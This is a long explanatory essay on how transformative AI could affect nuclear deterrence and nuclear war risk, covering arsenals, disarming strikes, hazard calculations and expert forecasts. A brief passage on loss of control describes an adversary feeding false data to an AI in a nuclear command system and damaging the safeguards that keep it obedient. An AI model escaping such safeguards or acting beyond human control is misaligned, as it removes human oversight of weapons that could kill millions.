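# What happens to nuclear war risk after transformative AI arrives

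## How nuclear deterrence works and what advanced AI could change

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons. Since the late 1950s the largest of them have avoided full-scale war with each other, partly because each expects that launching a nuclear attack would lead to its own destruction. Transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes the economy and military power about as much as the industrial revolution did, could leave deterrence intact, break it, or replace it with something else. Writers on security and on AI disagree about which will happen, and therefore about whether nuclear war will become more or less likely once such AI exists.

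### Deterrence and the second strike

A threat to retaliate deters only if enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out. A country that can absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with devastating force has a second-strike capability. When two rivals both have one, each knows that striking first would lead to its own destruction, a condition called mutual assured destruction. The size of an arsenal matters less than its chance of surviving. A large force that an enemy could destroy on the ground is a poor deterrent. It also makes a crisis more dangerous, because the enemy has an incentive to strike first and the owner has an incentive to launch before it loses the weapons.

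States protect their weapons by hiding them, moving them, hardening them, or spreading them over several kinds of launcher. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed these methods on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The best public source for the American numbers is *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

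Submarines are the hardest part of the American nuclear force to attack. The navy has fourteen that can fire ballistic missiles. Perhaps ten to twelve of them carry missiles at any given time, with about 970 warheads in total. That is roughly eighty to a hundred per submarine, so a single survivor could devastate a country. Submarines can stay under water for months, and seawater blocks radar, so an enemy has to listen for a very quiet vessel in a noisy ocean. On land, 400 missiles sit in hardened silos with one warhead each. An enemy knows where every silo is but needs close to a direct hit to destroy one. The United States also has 65 bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and crews can disperse them or keep them in the air during a crisis.

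Other states have chosen differently. Britain puts all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China drive some of their missiles around on heavy trucks, which American governments considered politically impossible at home. China has also loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, according to a US Defense Department assessment that Kristensen and Korda report. It is building satellites and radars that could let it fire before incoming warheads land. Launching on warning keeps silo missiles usable, but leaders would have only minutes to decide, on sensor data alone, because a land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China.

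Surviving weapons are of little use if nobody can order their launch. States therefore also protect nuclear command and control, the people, sensors and communications through which they detect an attack and order a response. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American network, while an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute puts the number above 250. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Britain and Russia have also prepared for the death of their leaders. A British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack had wiped out the national command, and Russia reportedly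 still maintains it.

Strategists have long disagreed about how much of a nuclear arsenal must survive an attack in order to deter it. In Winter-Levy's account, most academics hold that unless an attacker can destroy practically everything, the size of what remains hardly matters, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. American policy has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is vastly better than losing twenty, so it is worth threatening an enemy's weapons even if some would survive. AI may well improve counterforce (attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command, as opposed to its cities) without ever perfecting it. If AI let an attacker destroy nine-tenths of an arsenal instead of half, the academic view implies that little would change apart from the fear this caused, while the damage-limitation view implies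 that it could change what a leader dares to do. Technical measurements cannot settle the dispute, because what counts as unacceptable damage depends on the leader and on what is at stake.

### The nine arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear powers held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The stockpile column below includes only warheads that armed forces could use, while the last column also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

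| State | On missiles or at bases | In storage | Usable stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
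| All nine | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

About 2,100 to 2,200 of these warheads sit on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total has fallen a long way from its 1986 peak of about 70,300 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Federation of American Scientists, 2025). Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, and the total now falls only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling warheads they had already retired. But the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow*, 2026).

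All of these numbers are estimates, and making them is getting harder. New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Analysts estimate North Korea's arsenal from the plutonium and enriched uranium it may have produced. That material might be enough for at least 90 warheads, and analysts guess that North Korea has assembled about 60.

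### Why wealth does not buy obedience

Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. James Fearon, a political scientist, builds on this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, which RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House produced together. He uses North Korea to explain what nuclear weapons changed. Its population is about half of South Korea's, 7 percent of the United States' and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before 1945, a state in that position would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power.

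Fearon compares wars between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger, stronger or more skilled side could win even if it cared less about the prize. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk that the crisis turns nuclear or, at the extreme, by using a few nuclear weapons. A side that is losing the conventional battle can still raise its bid, so caring more about the outcome counts at least as much as having more tanks. For example, Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him, and the United States has not managed to make him stop building nuclear warheads, even though it has thousands more than he does.

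North Korea is an imperfect test because, as Fearon notes, Seoul is within reach of the North's conventional missiles, so an invader would risk an attack on the city even if the North had no nuclear weapons. But the same pattern appears between the United States and Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Winter-Levy points out that this gives the United States little leverage over the issues Russia cares about most.

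Nuclear deterrence has limits. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives the example of Ukraine, which Russia invaded despite the American arsenal because a nuclear threat on Ukraine's behalf would not have been believable. A country that fell behind in AI might keep its own territory safe but still lose proxy wars and influence abroad. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

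The contrast implies that an enormous economic lead from AI would make a state much stronger but would not settle a nuclear crisis, in which states compete by raising the chance of nuclear war. They raise it furthest where both sides care intensely about the outcome, as over Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir or Taiwan. If AI leaves second-strike forces intact, weaker nuclear states will still be protected, but the danger of nuclear war will remain for everyone.

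### What counts as advanced AI

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, while two other common terms describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Goldstein and Salib cite, AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The distinction between ability and effect matters because AGI could exist for some time before it transforms anything. Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, testing and trained troops, and Fearon expects that turning the idea into a working force will take thousands of small decisions, which people will argue over.

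Fearon uses "AGI" loosely, for everything from present-day models to superintelligence. He treats "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as more a placeholder than a definition, and prefers to ask what such a system still could not do, such as travel faster than light or predict a general's private coin toss. This is a sensible way to keep the discussion rigorous, but it depends heavily on knowing the limits in advance.

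In mid-2026, AI was still far from transforming military power but had begun to reach the relevant fields. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes AI assistance as relatively mature in software but much less developed in the other kinds of engineering that aerospace projects need. He points to OpenAI's discoveries in mathematics and physics, and to Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed that AI could find software vulnerabilities. The military change he considers, a tenfold fall in the cost of developing and building hardware, could come by the mid-2030s. AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda assume that it mainly helps with maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not with targeting or launch decisions, but secrecy makes this hard to check.

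Transformative AI will therefore arrive over a period of time, and rivals may disagree about when that period began. Even after American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe it. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there will be no comparable way to detect the first superintelligence. States could spend years acting on wrong guesses about how far ahead or behind they are.

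### Three ways to undo a second strike

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani name three ways a state could take away a rival's ability to retaliate. It could destroy the rival's weapons in a disarming, or "splendid", first strike, which would require locating every submarine and mobile launcher at nearly the same time. It could cut off command, by physical attack or hacking, so that the surviving weapons receive no order to fire. Or it could intercept the missiles after launch, with defences good enough that the threat of retaliation no longer deters.

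These methods can support each other. A cyberattack that disables a command network for an hour might give the attacker time to find more launchers, and missile defence might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. An attacker could therefore hope to succeed without doing any of the three perfectly. Combining them is difficult, however, because thousands of parts would have to work together the first time, against a country trying to stop the attack, and nobody can rehearse it on the real target.

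Fearon doubts that AGI could give anyone high confidence of success against a well-prepared nuclear force. Pimpale thinks that cost rather than physical limits has protected deterrence so far, and that a state with a large AI lead could afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that nobody has been able to pay for. Much of their disagreement is about whether a rival can respond cheaply. If using decoys and hiding launchers remains cheaper than finding the launchers, falling costs for the leader may not be enough to undermine deterrence.

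### Two expectations and four possible worlds

Whether deterrence survives AI is a separate question from whether nuclear risk falls. Deterrence could survive and leave the world with another century of crises over places like Taiwan or Kashmir, in which each side raises the risk of nuclear war until one backs down. It could also collapse and, after a very dangerous period, leave only one state with usable nuclear weapons, so that no other state could fight a nuclear war against it.

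People who expect the danger to fall think either that something will end the competition between states or that states will understand each other better. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps places the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states misjudge each other's progress. She suggests that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding. That is a real possibility, but it seems to require each rival to trust what its systems report about the other.

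Those who expect the danger to persist or grow argue that frightened states build more warheads, speed up their launch decisions and hand launch authority to lower ranks. Winter-Levy thinks second-strike forces will probably survive but still worries about these reactions, since mobile launchers that drive faster to avoid detection have more accidents. States could react this way even if AI could not disarm anyone. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

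Behind these expectations lie four quite different worlds, and writers often argue past each other because they have different ones in mind.

In one scenario, a state, coalition or AI system gets so far ahead that no rival can resist or punish it. Goldstein and Salib sketch how this might happen. A nuclear power whose AGI could disable other arsenals would soon be the only nuclear power left, able to demand tribute or annex territory. They consider this outcome dire, but it would rule out war between nuclear powers while the monopoly lasted, so it is one reason to expect lower nuclear risk.

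States could reach a similar result through a binding agreement, without any of them winning. They might limit the weapons themselves or the technologies that threaten those weapons. Pimpale mentions caps on satellite constellations, interceptors and the computing power used for military research, but he objects that the leading state has little reason to sign a treaty that helps only the state behind it. Agreement therefore looks more plausible when states are nearly equal, or before anyone knows who will win.

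In a multipolar world, several independent powers have advanced AI and none has a decisive advantage. This is the scenario closest to the present, and roughly the one that Fearon's argument leads to. Second-strike forces remain, and methods for both hiding and finding them improve. Nuclear risk depends on how often the powers quarrel and how well they manage their quarrels.

The last possibility is that humans lose control to AI. Fearon says he has no considered view on this danger, and strategists have written far less about it than about rival states. The Modern War Institute essay describes one route, in which an enemy feeds false data to an AI inside a nuclear command system and damages the safeguards that kept the system obedient. Deterrence theory gives little guidance here because it assumes opponents with cities and lives to lose.

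Which of these worlds comes about will depend heavily on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman and how fast those gains show up in military hardware. Winter-Levy expects dangerous windows whenever AI produces military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. Visibility also matters, because rivals would notice an ocean full of new sensors or a sky full of interceptors and could start on countermeasures, but they might not notice that an adversary's software had become much better at analyzing the satellite images it already had.

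## What it means for nuclear risk to peak before advanced AI arrives

The claim that nuclear risk will peak before transformative AI arrives could mean that the most dangerous single year comes before arrival, that most of this century's chance of nuclear war falls before it, or that most of the expected harm does. One of these can easily be true when another is false, and people sometimes defend one and then draw conclusions from another. A government deciding how to handle next year's crises needs to know the risk in single years, while anyone asking whether the world would be safe after getting through the arrival of AI needs to know the totals.

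### Adding up the risk

The annual hazard is the chance that nuclear war begins in a given year if it has not begun before. To find the risk over several years, multiply the chances of getting through each year and subtract the result from one:

Cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here h₁ is the hazard in the first year and hₙ is the hazard in the last. Small hazards build up faster than most people expect. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* gives the example of a traveller who takes 100 flights, each with a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay. By the formula, the chance of at least one long delay is 63%.

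Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard is 1% a year for the ten years before AI arrives and 0.3% a year for the seventy years after. The first ten years give a risk of 9.6%. The next seventy add 17.2 percentage points because there are so many of them, so nearly two-thirds of the risk comes after arrival even though the hazard peaks before it. If the later hazard is 0.05% a year instead, those seventy years add only 3.1 points, and most of the risk comes before arrival. The two periods contribute equally when the later hazard is about 0.16% a year, so the hazard has to fall roughly sixfold and stay there for seventy years for even half of the total risk to come before arrival.

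The date of arrival matters about as much as the hazards. All the rows below cover eighty years and use invented numbers.

| Years before arrival | Hazard before | Hazard after | Risk before arrival | Points added after | Share before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.3% | 9.6% | 17.2 | 36% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.05% | 9.6% | 3.1 | 75% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 20.5 | 9% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.3% | 26.0% | 10.3 | 72% |

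Two people could agree on how dangerous the world is with and without advanced AI and still disagree about whether most of the nuclear risk comes before or after AI arrives, because one expects it in two years and the other in thirty.

Expected harm is the chance of a war multiplied by how bad it would be. In the second row, the early period has three times the risk of the later one. But if a later war did four times as much damage, because arsenals had grown or new weapons had joined them, most of the expected harm would still come after advanced AI arrives. Claims about harm are the hardest to support because they depend on both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war, which Scouras (2019) describes as highly uncertain in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*. Much of the uncertainty about consequences is about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block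 sunlight and ruin harvests. Some forecasters think a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, and others doubt that even a global nuclear war would.

### Why the danger might come early

Sarah Kreps makes the most direct case for an early peak in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues. She starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in the 1970s. In this dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for attack or defence tends to assume the worst and build up its own forces, and it may decide to strike before the rival grows stronger. Kreps thinks AI makes this worse because states can use satellites to count missiles but not to track progress in datasets, code and private computing clusters. Companies also do much of the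 leading research, so a corporate decision could start an escalation that neither government intended.

Kreps thinks AGI would be more like a forecasting service than a weapon. Leaders considering a blockade could use it to estimate the effects on the rival's domestic politics, or the odds that proxy forces would join in. If both sides ran similar simulations, they would at least have a roughly shared picture of where each move might lead. Governments and companies would run their own systems and keep their code to themselves, but agree on common protocols for inputs, stress tests and outputs. Kreps considers a single system under the United Nations implausible.

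Kreps makes two assumptions that matter a lot here. The first is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, with partial versions arriving sooner. The second is that the main governments and companies can see one another's benchmark results and the scale of their training runs, though not their designs. A long wait gives pre-AGI risk time to build up, as in the last row of the table. Miles Brundage, who contributed another chapter to the same collection, predicts that computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period before AGI will be too short to contain much of the century's risk, however tense it is. The transparency assumption is more awkward for Kreps's argument, because it removes much of the secrecy she blames for the danger.

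Kreps answers several objections. Development could be slow and fragmented, producing secret, unregulated "almost-AGIs" that fail in unpredictable ways. Governments that share a system could share its mistakes and treat its output as neutral truth. Even rare false outputs could compound over a chain of decisions and lead to escalation. She proposes combining speed with openness. States could verify development by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, and militaries could test systems early and agree in advance how to respond to known faults. She concedes that a state that discloses its work while its rival hides its own could lose out, and that China might prefer secrecy. But she thinks even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation, so they could disclose a little at a time.

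This answer is reasonable for faulty systems but less convincing for secrecy, because a state that believes it is about to win has the least reason to disclose anything. Her historical example also points to a later peak than she suggests. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other badly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Those crises came after nuclear weapons arrived. If AI follows the same course, the worst misunderstandings will come in the first years after it arrives, while states are still learning what it can do.

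Better prediction would also leave some reasons for war in place. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that a state could attack because it correctly foresaw its own defeat. Nuclear powers currently restrain themselves partly because they expect retaliation if they break the rules. A state far enough ahead in AI might be able to take control of the world without fear of retaliation, so nothing would hold it to a promise of restraint. A rival that foresaw this might decide to go to war before it became helpless. In the bargaining theory of war, this is a commitment problem, in which a growing power cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength.

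The danger can therefore arrive before the technology does. If a new technology will make a disarming strike possible next year, the state that would lose its deterrent has a reason to act this year. Cotton-Barratt adds that fast research would give states more secrets about their own strength, and that leaders might misread a situation with no precedent. A leader who expects AI to keep him in power without public support would also have less reason to avoid an unpopular war. AI could also reduce the danger, for instance by inspecting weapons sites or arbitrating treaties, but Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to grow before anyone trusts such tools enough to use them.

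Cotton-Barratt's rough starting guess, before looking at any mechanism, is that AI might be as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Those odds imply a higher expected risk. If the risk is now 0.1% a year, equal chances of 0.01% and 1% average about 0.5%, five times the present level. He expects the risk to rise as the world approaches and passes through takeoff, so his argument supports a peak around AI's arrival more than one clearly before it.

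However, a state would attack a rival that has a second-strike capability only if it thought that subordination was about as bad as its own destruction and that its own weapons would soon stop protecting it. If second-strike forces survive AI, as Fearon expects, a state that falls behind can still deter an invasion. States therefore have a motive for early war only in a fairly narrow situation, in which the state ahead in AI cannot yet disarm its rival but soon will be able to, though governments could wrongly believe they were in that situation.

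A frightened state also has the less drastic option of attacking only its rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a series of escalating attacks, from espionage through covert tampering with training runs and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to stop any state from racing for dominance, and they think strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary. They also point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Preventive sabotage could raise nuclear risk by starting an escalation between nuclear powers. A successful stalemate would postpone superintelligence, so the world would live for longer with whatever nuclear risk it already has.

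### Risks that build up and risks of a transition

Whether such a delay is good or bad depends on whether the risks involved are state risks or step risks, a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows the longer that condition lasts. A step risk comes from making a transition, and it ends when the transition is over. Moving faster reduces a state risk but does not reliably reduce a step risk. Bostrom compares a step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

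Bostrom treats nuclear war in a world without a common authority as a state risk, since the chance of it accumulates for as long as that world lasts. The war that Cotton-Barratt worries about is closer to a step risk. If s is the step risk, with m years before the transition and n years after it, the total becomes:

Cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − h_before)^m × (1 − s) × (1 − h_after)^n

The invented example has ten years at 1% annual risk and seventy at 0.05%. If the transition between them adds a one-time risk of 5%, the early years contribute 9.6 percentage points to the total risk, the transition 4.5 and the later years 3.0. If the transition takes two years, its risk is about 2.5% a year, higher than in either other period. Annual risk therefore peaks during the transition, even though most of the total risk comes before it.

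The case for delaying advanced AI also depends on the annual nuclear hazard. At 1% a year, waiting another ten years adds almost nine percentage points of nuclear risk, which is more than the step risk in the example. At 0.1% a year, it adds about one point, so a delay that cut the step risk from 5% to 3% would be worthwhile even if nuclear war were the only risk considered.

The step risk ends when the transition to advanced AI is over, but the state risk may continue, because the world could still have several nuclear powers with no authority over them. For the early years to hold most of the century's risk, AI would have to change that condition, which a single dominant power or a binding agreement might do. In a multipolar world, the countries would go back to accumulating risk each year, perhaps at a lower rate and perhaps not.

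### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is a much broader version of the same claim. It holds that humanity's risk of destroying itself is unusually high now, but will fall to a very low level and stay there if we get through this period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is probably the best-known recent defence of the idea.

*High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), by the philosopher David Thorstad, criticises the hypothesis, though its main target is the belief that high existential risk makes it astronomically valuable to reduce that risk. Suppose every century has the same value v and the same risk r of ending humanity. Getting through this century is then worth v/r on average, counting this century and all the later ones that humanity can expect. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through it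 by f × r. The cut is therefore worth f × r × v/r, which simplifies to f × v. Removing all of this century's risk is worth v, the value of one century, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. When the risk is higher, removing it is more likely to save humanity, but the future that humanity can expect afterwards is shorter because later centuries are just as dangerous.

Reducing risk now has astronomical value only if later risk falls steeply and stays low, as the time of perils hypothesis claims. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are too weak. People hope that humanity will become wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, or that settling space will put some people out of danger. None of these would obviously reduce risk by enough and soon enough.

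Thorstad's demand for a mechanism also applies to nuclear risk, although he is writing about extinction over many centuries and a nuclear war need not cause extinction. Anyone who thinks most of the century's nuclear risk will come before AI arrives has to explain what would lower the hazard and keep it low. The hope that AI could end rivalry between states is at least more specific than the hope that people will grow wiser. The improvement would also have to last for decades. In the invented example, if a sixfold improvement lasted for only twenty of the seventy years, most of the risk would come after arrival.

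### What published forecasts imply

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median estimates were 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The nuclear specialists' median estimates for the same dates were 1%, 3.4% and 8%.

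These totals imply an average annual hazard for each period. The specialists, for example, gave the world a 99% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe up to 2030 and a 96.6% chance up to 2050. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.976 for the twenty years between, and the twentieth root of that is 0.9988, or a hazard of about 0.12% a year. The table shows the results of the same calculation for every group, counting 2022 to 2030 as nine years.

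| Group | 2022–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | Share of the risk to 2100 that falls after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 54% |
| Nuclear specialists | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 58% |
| Experts in other fields | 0.16% | 0.13% | 0.09% | 50% |
| General existential-risk experts | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 57% |
| Public | 0.45% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 40% |

The hazard is nearly flat in the specialists' forecasts and falls by about a third after 2050 in the superforecasters'. Only the public's forecasts have a pronounced early peak. Specialists and superforecasters both place more than half of the century's nuclear risk after 2050, so anyone who accepts their medians and expects transformative AI before then should expect most of that risk to come after it arrives. These numbers are rough because only 13 nuclear specialists answered and the median for each date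 may come from a different person.

The hazard in such a table can fall even if no one expects the world to become safer. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is either zero every year or 1% every year, with equal probability. Her estimate for the first year is 0.5%. After fifty years without a war, the zero-hazard case looks more likely, so her estimate for the next year falls to 0.38%, although the hazard has not changed in either case. Part of the decline after 2050 could come from this kind of averaging.

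Two years later, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed many more nuclear experts for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or roughly 0.05% to 1% a year. The 1% in the invented example is therefore on the high side, but many experts would accept it.

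Estimates of nuclear risk depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030 at 4%. That is about 0.45% a year, eight times their hazard for the death of a tenth of humanity. In late 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 20% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon as an act of war by 2050, or nearly 0.9% a year. Killing 10 million people is far easier than killing a tenth of humanity, yet the superforecasters of 2024 gave it a slightly lower annual hazard than those of 2022 gave the larger disaster. This discrepancy may be partly because the two groups were different and the 2022 tournament began a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, but it is still a good reason not to rely on small differences between surveys.

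Individual estimates can differ even more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon over the following month. Their answers spanned seven orders of magnitude, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Carnegie also found extraordinary uncertainty in its own workshops on hypothetical crises with North Korea, Russia and China, which it attributes mainly to real disagreement about how escalation works.

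Williams and colleagues also asked how forecasts would change if particular events happened by 2030. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would triple the median expert's estimate of nuclear risk, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. Both could happen before transformative AI arrives, so an early peak might have little to do with AI. The median expert's forecast would not change if ballistic missile submarines became easier to detect. That fits poorly with the fear that AI will destabilise deterrence by exposing submarines, although they could become easier to detect by 2030 without anyone being able to find all of them at once. The median expert expected nuclear risk to fall by a fifth, and the median superforecaster by 7%, if the five permanent members of the UN Security Council jointly assessed AI in nuclear command systems and suspended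 high-risk uses.

The main questions in the 2022 and 2024 surveys are not conditional on whether AGI exists, so each answer averages over futures with early AGI, late AGI and none. In a newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity from any cause and about a catastrophe on that scale directly caused by AI, but neither question isolates nuclear war.

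Some Metaculus questions concern the world after AGI. In October 2025, 34 forecasters gave a combined 30% on a question by the user will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* Deterrence could stop holding without a war if one country became able to disarm the others, so this is not a 30% chance of nuclear war. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, 36 forecasters gave 10% in 2024, and the estimate fell to 8% by October 2025. Spread over five years, 10% is about 2.1% a year, nearly nine times the expert median for nuclear catastrophe in the 2024 survey. But a world war might not involve nuclear weapons, and the question's wording could include a war fought before AGI.

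None of these forecasts compares the chance of nuclear catastrophe with and without AGI. A survey could do so by asking the same people to estimate that chance for each decade of the century, once assuming AGI arrives by 2035 and once assuming it does not arrive before 2100.

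## Whether AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons

The argument that the transition to transformative AI would be dangerous depends partly on whether AI could make a disarming first strike work. So does the argument that the world would be more peaceful afterwards under one dominant power.

The attacker has to complete five steps. First, it detects objects that might be nuclear weapons, using satellites, sonar, intercepted signals or spies. Second, it identifies the real launchers and submarines among them. Third, it tracks each one continuously, because they move and an hour-old position is of little use. Fourth, it strikes every target at nearly the same moment, since the first explosions will alert the remaining crews. Fifth, it confirms what it has destroyed, in time to strike again before a survivor fires. This last step is hard because the attacker can check the targets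 on its list but can't tell whether the list left any out.

AI would help most with detecting, identifying and tracking weapons, because these tasks largely consist of interpreting data. The strike itself still depends on missiles, fuses and crews. The locations of silos are already known, and the main uncertainty is whether the missiles will still be inside when the warheads land. The dispute is therefore mostly about submarines, mobile launchers and the communications that connect them to their leaders.

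### The case that hiding is getting harder

The current debate began before today's AI. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was eroding the two main ways of protecting an arsenal. Accurate missiles had undermined hardening, and major advances in remote sensing were undermining concealment. They thought this explained why nuclear states kept competing for military advantage when deterrence should have made it pointless. They advised the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid shrinking its arsenal. In an earlier essay, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they had warned that deterring nuclear use during a conventional war would be much harder than most analysts believed.

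The argument is strongest for silos, because destroying them depends mostly on accuracy. It is weaker for submarines, and an attacker that could destroy every American silo but no submarines would not have disarmed the United States. Snyder and Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable.

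Hendrycks and colleagues go further, suggesting that AI could produce a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could not hide, and that it might pinpoint every mobile launcher. A state with such abilities could gain what they call a strategic monopoly, giving it control over its rivals' fate. They list these possibilities in a few sentences and do not work out how any of them would operate. Their argument rests on the more general expectation that superintelligence would speed up all military research at once, so that some breakthroughs would come in areas nobody is watching.

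### One hundred launchers

Simple arithmetic shows how good the attacker would have to be. Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If an attack has a 98% chance of destroying each launcher, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 13% chance of destroying all 100. To be 95% confident of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate per launcher of 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95%, which means failing about once in 2,000 attempts instead of once in 50.

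| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 98% | 13% | 2 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.95% | 95% | 0.05 |

Even a 98% success rate is hard to achieve, because several steps must all work. If detection, identification, tracking and the strike each work 99.5% of the time, all four succeed about 98% of the time. Reaching 99.95% overall would require each step to work nearly 99.99% of the time.

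The calculation treats failures as independent, but many real failures would share a cause. A storm could hide twenty launchers at once, or the recognition software could miss every launcher under a new kind of camouflage. Shared causes can help the attacker. If the whole 2% failure rate came from one shared fault, the average number of survivors would still be two, but the attacker would have a 98% chance of destroying all 100 launchers, instead of 13%, and a 2% chance of destroying none.

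However, a shared fault also limits how confident the attacker can be. If there is a 10% chance that the defender can fool the whole system, no improvement in tracking individual launchers will raise the chance of success above 90%. The attacker also has to estimate that 10%. It can measure ordinary reliability by testing the system on its own trucks, but these tests will not reveal a trick that the defender has saved for a war.

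Decoys force an attacker either to use more warheads or to risk missing real launchers. If the defender adds 900 fake launchers to 100 real ones, firing two warheads at each would take 2,000 warheads, more than the 1,770 or so that the United States keeps on missiles or at bases. The attacker could instead try to target only the real launchers. But if it mistakes just 1% of them for fakes, its chance of destroying each one falls from 98% to about 97%, and its chance of destroying all of them falls from 13% to 5%.

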